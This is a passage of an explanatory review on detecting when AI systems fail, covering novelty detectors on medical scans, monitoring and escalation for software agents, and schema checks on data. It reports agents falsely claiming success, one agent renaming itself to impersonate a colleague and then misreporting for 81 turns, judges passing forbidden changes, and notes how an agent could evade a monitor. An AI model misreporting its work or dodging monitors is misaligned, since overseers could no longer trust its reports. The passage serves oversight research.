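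Suppose a detector could identify the outside scans perfectly, with a novelty AUROC of 100%. If it were used to find bad outlines, it would flag 95 good ones and catch only 5 of the 18 failures, because the other 13 were on the centre's own scans. Its sensitivity would be 28% and its specificity 80%. The AUROC of a yes-or-no detector is the average of the two, here 54%, barely better than guessing. Novelty is a useful sign of error only if unfamiliar scans fail much more often than familiar ones, and here the rates were 5% and 3%.

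Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, simulated such a perfect novelty detector on small photographs and images of house numbers. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the model's errors, and all the errors it missed were on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were blurred or brightened versions of familiar ones, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

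Real detectors show the same difference between spotting unfamiliar images and spotting wrong diagnoses. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, trained models on breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then tested them on images with annotations. For one model, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 77% at spotting the annotated images but 53% at spotting wrong diagnoses. Maximum probability had AUROCs of 56% and 66% on the same two tasks. On skin photographs, where the unfamiliar feature was a ruler, Mahalanobis distance was again clearly better at spotting the unfamiliar images, but the two methods were nearly equal at spotting wrong diagnoses.

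A ruler in an image changes how the image looks but not the diagnosis, so a model can be right about an image that is far from its training data. Anthony and Kamnitsas also found that such marks sometimes raised the model's confidence. This may be because a mark resembles a pattern that appeared with a particular diagnosis in the training images.

### Finding bad outlines in a working liver tool

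Bennett and colleagues' study covers 73 sites in eight countries. The scans came from routine care and had no correct outlines for comparison, so the researchers had to define failure themselves. To set thresholds, one radiologist checked a separate set of 400 scans and counted an outline as a failure if at least 10% of the liver's slices needed editing, which gave 52 failures. For the 500 test scans, three readers scored each outline from 1 to 5. An outline counted as a failure if at least two of the three readers scored it 1 to 3, meaning it needed major editing or worse.

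The team compared six detectors. Three use the probabilities of the finished model: maximum probability, energy, and maximum probability after temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant to soften overconfident answers. The other three measure disagreement among five versions of the model, each trained on a different part of the data. The tool already runs all five for every scan, so comparing them adds little computation.

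One of these measures disagreement voxel by voxel. Another, pairwise Dice, uses the Dice score, which is twice the volume that two outlines share divided by the sum of their volumes. The team introduced the third, pairwise surface Dice, which measures how much of the two outlines' surfaces lies within 2 mm of each other. Surface Dice is more sensitive to the edge than the Dice score, which can be high for a large organ even when its edge is badly drawn.

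| Detector | AUROC, own scans (%) | AUROC, outside scans (%) | Failures caught, of 18 | Good outlines flagged, of 482 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 64 | 60 | 9 | about 120 |
| Energy | 55 | 37 | 4 | about 100 |
| Temperature scaling | 56 | 47 | 3 | about 30 |
| Voxel disagreement | 78 | 97 | 15 | about 190 |
| Pairwise Dice | 91 | 100 | 16 | about 110 |
| Pairwise surface Dice | 97 | 100 | 18 | about 70 |

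With pairwise surface Dice, a person would check about 86 outlines instead of all 500, and roughly one in five of the outlines checked would be a failure.

The perfect sensitivity is less certain than it looks. The study's 95% confidence interval is 1.00 to 1.00, but it comes from resampling the observed cases, which cannot produce a miss when the sample has none. An exact calculation for 18 catches out of 18 puts the lower limit at about 81%. Unusually, the detector also did better on the test scans than on the scans used to tune it. This is probably because the definition of a failed outline changed. The radiologist who labelled the tuning scans would have failed 10% of the centre's own test outlines, while the majority vote failed 3%. The detector may therefore miss outlines that one strict reader would reject.

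Setting a threshold this way requires examples of real failures, and a good model produces few of them. At the 3% failure rate in the centre's own test scans, a hospital would have to review about 1,500 outlines to find 50 failures. The threshold also may not work as well at other hospitals, since it flagged 12% of good outlines on the centre's own scans and 23% on outside scans.

Bennett and colleagues warn that a threshold may also work less well after a model update, so that staff have to collect failures again. The tool flags a scan when the five versions disagree on an average of more than 0.33% of the surface, so an update that made them agree slightly less on ordinary livers could send many good outlines to the reader.

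### When a model is confident and completely wrong

Disagreement between models can't reveal a mistake they all make. Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026), in *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, compared three kinds of network that outline liver tumours. A convolutional network builds up an image from local patterns, a transformer relates distant parts of it directly, and a state-space model processes it as a sequence. The researchers trained all three on the same 103 patients with treated liver cancer and tested them on 133 scans from two other collections.

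The three models largely failed on the same patients. When a patient's tumours totalled less than 5 mL, each model missed them completely in 61–76% of cases. Such patients made up 2% of the training set but 31% of the larger test collection. Averaging the three models' probabilities did not beat the best single model. If all three models miss a small tumour, they agree, so a detector based on disagreement would not flag the scan.

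The models differed in how confident they were when they failed. For scans on which a model's outline missed the tumour entirely, the researchers recorded the highest tumour probability the model assigned anywhere in the scan. In the two collections, this averaged 0.41 and 0.46 for the convolutional model, 0.44 and 0.28 for the state-space model, and about 0.98 in both for the transformer. In one patient with a 127 mL liver tumour, the transformer outlined part of the spleen instead, with a top probability of 0.999.

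Much of the other two models' low confidence comes from blank outlines. A voxel counts as tumour only if its probability is above 0.5, so a model whose highest probability is 0.4 outlines nothing. In the larger collection, 22 of the convolutional model's 34 complete failures were blank, while the transformer never left a scan blank. A hospital can catch blank outlines by having a person read every scan on which the tool finds no tumour.

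Suppose a hospital sends a scan to a person for review whenever the model's highest probability is below 0.9. The averages for the larger collection imply that this rule would catch more than half of the complete failures of the convolutional and state-space models, but less than a quarter of the transformer's. The remaining failures would reach the clinician without that review, and their high probabilities would make them look like the model's best results.

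Kutlu and colleagues got better results by ranking scans by the average probability inside the outline, with blank scans ranked lowest. Sending the lowest-ranked half to a person cut complete failures among the remaining scans from 29% to zero for the convolutional model and from 22% to 7% for the transformer. But for the transformer, a cut-off chosen to keep 70% of scans in the smaller collection kept only 41% in the larger one, so people would have received about twice as many scans as planned.

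These results do not show that transformers in general are overconfident. The transformer had different training settings from the other two, and 103 patients is a small training set for a transformer. Starting from an encoder pretrained on 5,050 CT scans did not remove the overconfidence, though the researchers did not try longer training. A hospital should therefore check how confident its own model is on known failures before relying on a confidence trigger.

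### Separating scans and separating errors

In *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection*, van Lente, Pluim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to outline the prostate, bladder and rectum on MRI scans of men with prostate cancer. They used the repeated-runs method, with 50 runs per scan, and computed the mutual information, which is high when individual runs are confident but contradict each other. Its average over each scan separated 65 familiar scans from 10 unfamiliar ones without error, but that separation alone does not show whether the model's outlines were wrong. The unfamiliar scans came from healthy volunteers and used a different type of MRI, so both the people and the image contrast had changed.

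The outlines were worse on the unfamiliar scans, but not all were useless. The average Dice score fell from 95% to 78% for the bladder and from 86% to 65% for the prostate, and scores varied widely between volunteers. A novelty flag treats all ten scans alike, including any with a usable bladder outline. To find errors within a scan, the team used a different score, the entropy of the averaged prediction at each pixel. At least 70% of wrong pixels had an entropy above 0.10, while at least 97% of correct ones were at 0.05 or below. Many uncertain pixels lie along the organs' edges, where clinicians may also disagree.

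Almost every test image in one endoscopy study would count as unfamiliar, so the useful question was which answers to trust. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to recognise abnormal images of the digestive tract. With a random split of the data, the networks' combined AUROC was 99.4%. It dropped to 72.3% when they were trained only on images of one resolution and tested on 5,909 images of other resolutions. The smaller training set of 837 images may explain part of the drop, and images of different resolutions may also differ in other ways, such as the equipment used.

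All 5,909 images had a new resolution, so a detector that flagged new resolutions would have sent every one to a person. The researchers instead ranked the images by the entropy of the networks' average prediction and let the model abstain on the most uncertain ones. Accuracy was 68.3% on all images and 85.2% on the most certain quarter, so uncertainty still helped identify likely errors on these unfamiliar images.

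Leaving that quarter to the model alone would still be unsafe. The model's specificity on those images was 98.5%, but its sensitivity was only 61.1%. By calculation from these figures, the model called about 200 abnormal images normal among the 1,477 it kept. Recalibrating the probabilities brought the model's stated confidence much closer to its actual accuracy but left the AUROC unchanged.

### Should a detector look for novelty or failure?

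Guérin and colleagues argue that developers should judge a detector by the wrong answers it catches, since wrong answers cause harm. Failure is also easier to define than unfamiliarity. When the researchers brightened a set of photographs in steps, the model's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%, but no step marks the point where the photographs become unfamiliar. Developers can tell whether an answer is wrong by comparing it with the correct label. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) takes the same position and notes that even training data usually includes cases that the model gets wrong.

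But nobody can collect failures that have not happened yet. The failures in Bennett and colleagues' study included livers with large cysts and widespread metastases, and a threshold tuned on such cases may not work for a future scanner fault. Guérin and colleagues accept that novelty and failure coincide when the model has no label for a disease, because every answer it gives is then wrong.

A model can also be right for a bad reason. Anthony and Kamnitsas digitally removed the rulers and annotations from their images and found that some diagnoses were correct only when the mark was present. These diagnoses count as successes in a test of failure detection, but they could become errors at a hospital that marks its images differently.

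This reply supports looking for novelty, but it does not show that current detectors do it well. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model learns only the features it needs to tell its own labels apart. The researchers trained a model on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 54%, close to chance, because the model had not needed to learn features that separate dogs from cats. A detector could miss a rare disease that resembles a common one for the same reason.

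The two positions are compatible if developers test for failure on both familiar and unfamiliar data. *TrustLoRA* (2025) sets a suitable target: accept correct answers even if the image has changed in appearance, reject wrong ones, and reject every image of a class the model doesn't know. To measure this, a hospital needs familiar scans, scans that have changed in appearance, and scans of unknown classes, with the correct answer for each scan that has one.

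### How far the two can be combined

Anthony and Kamnitsas applied both kinds of check, first removing images far from the training data and then those the model diagnosed with low confidence. The remaining diagnoses were more accurate, and fewer of them depended on rulers or annotations, but the model diagnosed fewer cases. *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (2026) combines two signals from a single network that outlines brain tumours. These are entropy and how much the outline changes when the researchers alter the features that reflect how the scan was made. The two signals detected different failures, and averaging their rankings worked better than using either alone.

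Checks can also run at different stages. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The system first checks that the aircraft's position and angle are within the intended range, then whether the image has unusual brightness, colour or detail, and finally whether the model's internal signals resemble those of its past correct answers. An image taken in fog would pass the first check, because the aircraft's position is still normal, but might fail the second. Hospitals can check a scan's header, the image and the model's scores in the same order.

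Each added check brings its own false alarms. If two checks each pass 95% of the scans the model reads correctly, together they flag between 5% and 10% of those scans, depending on how much their false alarms overlap. Some errors will still pass both checks. Li and colleagues found that combining feature and confidence scores does not solve the underlying problem, because a new kind of object can have familiar features and get a confident answer. To catch such an error, a hospital needs evidence from outside the model, such as a radiologist's own reading or a later test result.

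## How can a software agent recognise that a task is beyond it?

An agent's own report is an unreliable sign of whether a task is beyond it. Outside checks on its steps, evidence and actions are more reliable, but each misses some kinds of failure.

### What changes when the AI acts in steps

Unlike an imaging model, an agent has no fixed set of training cases to compare a new task with, and each task produces a new sequence of files, screens and messages. A run can also go badly wrong without any step looking strange. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

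Small error rates add up over a long run. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it completes 82% of 20-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step ones. Real agents do survive many mistakes. Annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) found 381 mistakes in 50 failed runs and counted only one per run as critical, so a trigger that fired at every mistake would mostly fire on ones that did not decide the outcome. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) attributes long-task failures to first mistakes that the agent never corrects.

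Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs back to the initial fault, which typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The AI model Claude annotated the runs, and it often placed the initial fault earlier than human labellers had placed the decisive step. The exact figures therefore depend on what counts as the start of a failure.

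Other problems are not visible at the start. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests when agents ask for help by removing or obscuring details they need. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of these details when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description, so a single check before work begins would miss most of them.

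An agent usually gets an error message when its code is faulty, but often gets none when it makes a bad business decision. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that invented a rule that damaged LED boards belong in the fridge, then wrote working code to apply it. The agent in that study almost always reported success.

### Stated confidence

The easiest signal to obtain is the agent's own estimate of how likely it is to succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested such estimates from three models on 100 programming tasks. A fresh copy of each model estimated the chance of success before the work, during it and after reading the finished code. The estimates made after the work averaged 73% for GPT-5.2 Codex, whose true success rate was 35%. The averages were 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, against a true rate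 of 22%, and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, against 27%.

Rescaling GPT's estimates of its chance of success cut their average calibration error from 42 percentage points to 1. But all three models' estimates were nearly useless for ranking tasks by how likely they were to succeed, with AUROCs between 51% and 58%, where 50% is no better than guessing. Estimates made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than those made afterwards, possibly because plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer, although the differences could be due to chance.

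Claude's confidence estimates during the work were no more useful. On average, they fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, and they fell about as far in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. An escalation trigger based on falling confidence would have stopped both kinds of run.

The same weakness appears in a more recent and more capable agent, which operates a desktop computer through its screen (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026, *CURA*). It fully solved 290 of 361 tasks, and its average score was above the human reference. But 64 of its 71 failures ended with a claim of success, and it never used the command for reporting failure. One log contains the line "Wait, I've been going in circles", and the agent still declared that task done. Of the 331 runs that ended with a claim of success, 80.7% had succeeded, compared with 80.3% of all tasks, so the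 claim gave almost no information about whether a task had succeeded.

### Agreement between repeated runs

Another approach is to run the same task several times and measure how similar the actions or final answers are. Across 8,000 runs, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that agents were right more often on tasks where their runs agreed. Part of the reason is that easy tasks tend to produce both agreement and correct answers. Among the easy tasks, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was still 16.5 points higher when its runs were consistent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no such advantage and was right on over 90% of them either way.

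Comparing repeated runs fails when an agent keeps repeating the same bad plan. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, never solved 31 of 50 airline customer-service tasks, and its failed runs often resembled one another. Agreement between runs was worse than chance at identifying its successes. Repetition also multiplies the cost of running the agent, and it requires a safe copy of the system, because an agent that repeated a task five times on the live system could pay the same invoice five times.

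Using different models doesn't remove the problem. Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to forecast, before work began, whether each task would succeed or fail. All three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right.

*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which nine models were given 2,005 decisions about cancer patients. For 845 of these (42.1%), none of the models was fully correct. The best single model was fully correct on 34.2%, and even a perfect method of picking the right model for each decision would have reached only 57.9%. The models did worst on decisions that required moving the patient to a different part of the guidelines before choosing a treatment.

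The 42.1% figure includes 419 colorectal cancer cases in which the answer marked correct was the treatment described in a published case report, and such reports tend to describe unusual treatments. On the 1,586 questions drawn from guidelines, the figure was 35.7%. Many of the answers also earned partial credit, and all nine models were plainly wrong on only nine questions. The researchers did not measure how often the models gave the same wrong answer. But when all nine fell short, any answer they agreed on was inadequate, so a hospital can't treat agreement among models as proof of competence.

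### A second model as judge

Companies often have a second language model read the record of an agent's run and pass or fail it. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested such judges on 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop, in which the agent could change a database. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time when given the same conversation twice, but it agreed only 56.2% of the time with the benchmark's scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one.

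In 11 conversations, human annotators confirmed that the agent had made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation that did not qualify. An AI judge passed at least 10 of them, with or without the policy document. A judge built on a stronger model passed six without the document. With it, that judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly. The judges may have missed these errors because they read the conversation, which can end politely whether or not the change was allowed.

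The reviewing model's instructions may make some difference. When Kaddour and colleagues told it to look for bugs, AUROC rose from 55% to 64% for Claude and from 51% to 57% for Gemini, but did not improve for GPT. The gains could be due to chance, and the cost of a review more than doubled, to 52 cents.

A judge also needs the right evidence. Kumar and colleagues found that a model judging from a single screenshot did no better than chance. Im found that automatic checks before each database change did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. In the conversations Im traced, the summary given to the checks left out the order's status and the proof of the customer's identity, so the checks rejected valid requests. Wang and colleagues expect that independent judges could have caught many of the agents' failures by reading the evidence the agents ignored, but they did not test this.

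### Is there enough evidence?

A clinical agent that takes a history, orders tests and proposes a diagnosis may stop before it has the test result it needs. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, check for this just before the agent submits its diagnosis. Their system gives the same small model only the findings and asks it to rate whether they suffice for a diagnosis, on a five-level scale from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient". It hides the diagnosis and the reasoning so that a plausible explanation can't sway the rating.

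The system reads the probability that the model assigns to each level. It then subtracts the average probabilities that the model gives for empty or meaningless inputs, which corrects for any built-in preference among the options, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Write q₁ to q₅ for these corrected probabilities:

score = 0 × q₁ + 0.25 × q₂ + 0.5 × q₃ + 0.75 × q₄ + 1 × q₅

If q₃ is 0.1, q₄ is 0.3 and q₅ is 0.6, the score is 0.875. Qiu and colleagues tested what would happen if a hospital accepted the higher-scoring half of the diagnoses and sent the rest to clinicians:

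| Cases | Right, all cases | Right, accepted half |
|---|---|---|
| Seven acute conditions (551) | 84.0% | 98.9% |
| Four acute abdominal conditions (599) | 81.5% | 96.7% |
| Many specialties (274) | 48.2% | 55.5% |
| Liver cancer, full records (181) | 92.3% | 98.9% |
| Liver cancer, radiologists' conclusions removed | 86.2% | 94.5% |
| Liver cancer, no imaging | 79.0% | 84.6% |

For the seven acute conditions, three of the 276 accepted diagnoses were wrong. Agreement between five runs did equally well but needed five consultations per case. The probability the model assigned to the words in its diagnosis, another common signal, reached only 89.8%. Stated confidence was either 1.0 or 0.95 in more than 60% of cases, so no threshold could select the most confident half.

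The score rates the evidence, so it can be high even when the agent misinterprets that evidence. One patient with an inflamed gallbladder had a high score of 0.853, but the agent diagnosed a milder gallstone problem. Four more runs on the same ultrasound findings produced the correct diagnosis, so checking whether runs agreed would have helped. That check did not help with a patient who had tuberculosis of the nervous system. In three of five runs, the agent obtained a positive tuberculosis test but still diagnosed something else, and in the other two it never ordered the test.

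In the liver cases without imaging, about 15% of the accepted diagnoses were wrong, partly because a rule that accepts the better half of cases does so even when all of them are poor. Qiu and colleagues therefore have the hospital test the agent on its own mix of patients first. The hospital takes 120 to 300 of its cases with known diagnoses and allows automatic acceptance only if the lower confidence limit on accuracy in the accepted half is at least 95%. If single runs fail, it tries five-run agreement, and if that fails too, every case goes to a clinician. In 200 simulated trials per group, single runs nearly always passed for the seven acute conditions, while the abdominal cases mostly needed five runs. The many-specialty cases always went to clinicians, even with the threshold lowered to 90%.

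*MedHarness* (Wu and Zhang, 2026) uses a controller that can gather more evidence before deciding whether to answer. It first runs a quick check on the initial answer and accepts the answer if the check passes. If there is a conflict, it can consult a specialist model or look up medical knowledge, then repair the answer and check it again, or abstain. Wu and Zhang tested the controller on 512 cases, made up of skin photographs, retinal photographs and picture quizzes from a medical journal, and compared it with running every check on every case and always answering. With the controller, wrong answers fell from 139 to 74, while right answers fell only from 373 to 367, and it abstained on the other 71 cases.

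Nearly all of the improvement came from the retinal photographs, which account for 64 of the 65 wrong answers avoided and 64 of the 71 abstentions, as calculated from the published percentages. On the quizzes, wrong answers rose from 17.1% to 18.8%. The controller also saved little work on these cases, using 3.86 checks per case instead of 4. Simpler methods did worse. The unchecked first answers were right 58.8% of the time, but accepted answers were right 55.2% of the time when the method was to abstain if repeated answers disagreed, and 54.2% when it was to check the text alone. These were offline tests on existing datasets, with no clinicians involved.

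### A risk score over the steps so far

Kumar and colleagues built CURA to look for trouble in how an agent behaves. It reads the screenshots, written reasoning, actions and timings that the software already records, and makes no calls to a language model. At each step it computes six measures. One is how often the agent has recently written phrases such as "not working", and another is how far the next screen differs from the one a predictor trained on successful runs expected. CURA puts the measures on a common scale and adds them into a step score, Sₜ. A running total, Wₜ, then accumulates the evidence:

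Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5)

Step scores of 0.3, 2.5 and 3.5 would take the total from 0 to 0, 2 and 5. A low-scoring step lowers the total, so a single high score rarely triggers an alarm. CURA raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. This was about 17 when the researchers allowed false alarms on at most 10% of successful runs. They set the threshold using only successful runs, so a company would not have to collect failures first. The statistical guarantee covers only false alarms, not the share of failures CURA catches.

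At that setting, the alarm caught 42% of failures, half of them at least 31 steps before the run ended. In a stricter test on separate data, it caught 41%, compared with 34% for an alarm based only on how much text the agent had produced. Kumar and colleagues also computed a risk score for each finished run. The fifth of runs with the highest scores contained 52% of the failures. By calculation, about half the runs in that fifth were failures. However, the amount of text ranked finished runs almost as well as CURA, with an AUROC of 80.2% compared with 82.8%, because failed runs tend to be long.

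The team then tested whether they could use alarms to decide when to bring in help, which came from a stronger AI model, Claude Opus 5, rather than a person. They reran 70 failed tasks in two ways. When the stronger model took over the planning of every task from the start, it rescued 23. When it stepped in only after an alarm, which happened in 38 of the 70 reruns (54%), it also rescued 23.

The tie doesn't prove that the alarm picks the right runs. The stronger model replaced the plan in one arm and corrected the work midway in the other, and some tasks may have succeeded only because they got a second try. A fair test would also need help arriving at random moments, which the researchers did not try. Alarms can also harm runs that would have succeeded. At the same threshold, CURA flagged 46 of the 290 successful runs, and 8 of those failed when rerun with the stronger model on call. After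 these losses, the net gain was 15 tasks, from 290 solved to 305.

CURA is best at catching agents that struggle for a long time. It caught 61% of failures on tasks that used several applications, 22% on browser tasks and none on document or media-player tasks, where the agent tended to finish quickly and confidently. In one document task, the agent carried out its plan perfectly, but the plan was based on wrong assumptions about the required style. An agent could also deliberately avoid detection by keeping its runs short and leaving out the telltale phrases.

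An agent can rule out some tasks before it acts. The same desktop agent begins with a feasibility check, during which it can look at files, windows and the web but can't change anything. At this stage it refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks and no possible ones.

### Written rules

A written rule works without an estimate of the agent's confidence. A ban on changing user accounts would have stopped the agent that renamed itself Alex Turner, no matter how confident it was. But it is hard to choose conditions that match the failures an agent will actually have.

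*Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* (Sarkar, 2026) tests rules for REGLLM, an agent that answers questions about British financial regulation. If an answer cites no provision, the system blocks it and sends the question to a person. Other rules call for the agent to escalate questions outside its competence. In a test on 12 tasks with a crude word-matching agent, the rules raised the share of tasks correctly escalated, among those that needed it, from zero to two-thirds. They also reduced the number of tasks with unsafe actions from four to one.

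Sarkar then ran two pilots with a small language model on eight tasks, and the rules never intervened. The model cited a provision in every answer, so none broke the missing-citation rule, but a citation doesn't show that the provision supports the answer. Most runs that should have ended in escalation never reached a final answer for the rule to check.

The pilots were also meant to compare ways of training the model to escalate, but eight tasks were too few. Before any extra training, the same model made all the necessary escalations in one pilot and half of them in the other, under nominally identical settings. Training it to give better answers appeared to halve the share of necessary escalations it made in the first pilot and double it in the second. The task generator was set to make a quarter of the tasks call for escalation. If it did, each share was based on two tasks.

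Im had more success with a rule that compares whether a task calls for a database change with whether one happened. It caught all 11 forbidden changes without using a model. But the benchmark supplied the information about which tasks called for a change, and in real use somebody would have to specify when a change is allowed. Rules that make an action wait for a person's approval have the same problem.

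### When agents ask for help

Agents can also stop of their own accord. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, reports that its programming agent, Claude Code, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks it also stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. The company had Claude classify the reasons in a sample of 500,000 completed turns:

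| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords, tokens or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Most of these common reasons concern a choice that is the user's to make or information that the user has and the agent lacks, and none is that the task is too hard. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), so Claude probably also fails to ask some necessary questions.

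Trinh and colleagues measured both kinds of error. Each of their 300 tasks has three to five gaps that the agent can fill only by asking a simulated colleague. Recall is the share of gaps the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that address a real gap. The benchmark's main measure, Ask-F1, combines the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to fill four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. Four leading models from early 2026 solved 86–91% of the database tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but 5–39% when they had to ask for it. On programming tasks, the range fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. The drop is steep partly because the test requires an agent to fill every gap to pass. Even so, the best model on the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6,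 asked about only 61% of the gaps, and nearly half of its questions were irrelevant. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 14% of the gaps.

Timing matters as well. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, withheld part of the instructions and then supplied it at set points in the run. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on one set of tasks:

| When the agent got the missing information | Goal missing | Input data unspecified |
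|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that misunderstands the goal builds all its work on the mistake, so a late correction helps little. It can discover some facts about the input data on its own. A correction very late in the run may even disrupt the work. Some of these percentages are based on only a few tasks, but they suggest that an agent should clarify the goal before it starts.

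When Gulati and colleagues gave three models incomplete tasks and let them choose when to ask questions, the models often did not ask, or asked only partway through. Each model ran 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Training can help an agent recognise when a task is beyond it. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for a better Ask-F1, and it then asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in a domain where it had not trained. But a new model version can be less cautious than the one it replaces. On the guideline questions in Zhang and colleagues' cancer study, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped to ask for more evidence 155 times, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did so four times. The number of times the model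 chose a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible rose from 48 to 173.

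## Which changes in data, equipment or tools should trigger a review?

A system's test results apply to the data, equipment and tools it used during the test. If a supplier renames a column, a hospital installs a new scanner or a company rewrites the definition of a tool that an agent uses, those results may no longer describe how well the system works, even though the model is the same. These changes come from outside the system, but an agent can also propose its own, such as a database migration, which changes the structure of a database.

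A change made outside the system raises doubt about whether the system is still competent. A database migration written by the agent raises the same doubt, because the agent may have written it badly, but it also puts other systems at risk. The migration can work correctly for the agent's own task and still break a payroll report that reads the same table. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) describes a source file in which renaming one column from "customer_id" to "cust_id" puts fourteen downstream data models and two dashboards at risk.

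Outside developers routinely change the tools that software agents use. Many agents reach their tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to other software. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the version histories of 515 such servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

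### Checking data against a schema

A schema declares the fields, types, units and allowed values that data should have. Schema validation checks new data against the schema before a model or agent uses it. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes the system Google built for this purpose, which hundreds of product teams used to check several petabytes of data a day. One difficulty the paper lists is that machine-learning pipelines tend to keep running when the data has an unexpected pattern. If a field is missing, for example, a model may return a worse prediction instead of crashing as a conventional program might.

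The first step is to write the schema. TensorFlow Data Validation, a tool from the same Google platform, can infer one from existing data, and *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* describes software that profiles a dataset and suggests constraints. A person should still check the result, because a schema inferred from faulty data will accept the same faults.

The validator then goes through each new batch and records which fields are present, what type each value has, the smallest and largest values, and so on. It compares these with the schema, and each kind of mismatch needs a response that someone has chosen in advance. For a file of invoices, the choices might be:

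| The schema declares | The file contains | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A field called "invoice_id" | "inv_no" in its place | Hold the batch until someone confirms the rename |
| "amount" is a number | The text "see attached" | Hold that invoice |
| "amount" is in cents | A note giving the unit as euros | Hold the batch |
| "amount" is between 1,000 and 5,000,000 | 125 | Hold the batch |
| "status" is open, paid or disputed | "part-paid" | Hold that invoice and ask what the new value means |
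| No other fields | A new field, "cost_centre" | Log it and carry on, if nothing uses the field |

The unit check works only if the file states its unit, and many files don't.

### Cents, euros and tax

Suppose an agent loads a supplier's invoices every night under this schema, which requires "amount" to be between 1,000 and 5,000,000 cents (€10 to €50,000). One night the supplier's new billing software sends amounts in euros without stating the unit.

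| True amount | Value received | Type check | Range check | Amount if loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €80 | 80 | Pass | Fail | €0.80 |
| €125 | 125 | Pass | Fail | €1.25 |
| €640 | 640 | Pass | Fail | €6.40 |
| €2,400 | 2,400 | Pass | Pass | €24.00 |
| €18,000 | 18,000 | Pass | Pass | €180.00 |

All five values are numbers, so the type check passes. The three smallest invoices fail the range check, so the system holds the whole batch. If it held only those three, the two largest would go through and the company would record a debt of €20,400 as €204.

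Somebody has to ask the supplier or look at an original invoice before the agent changes the amounts. If the agent guessed the cause and multiplied everything by 100, it would be right in this case. But the same three alerts would appear if the supplier had started selling spare parts for a euro or two, and multiplying would then inflate each bill a hundredfold.

Suppose the supplier starts to include 20% value-added tax in "amount", which used to exclude it. A bill of 12,500 cents becomes 15,000. The type is right, the value is well within the range and the unit is still cents, so every check passes and the agent overstates each cost by 20%. To catch this, the company needs evidence from outside the field, such as the price on the purchase order. Shankar, Fawaz and Gyllstrom (2023) report that their own machine-learning pipelines had many cases of corrupted data despite schema validation.

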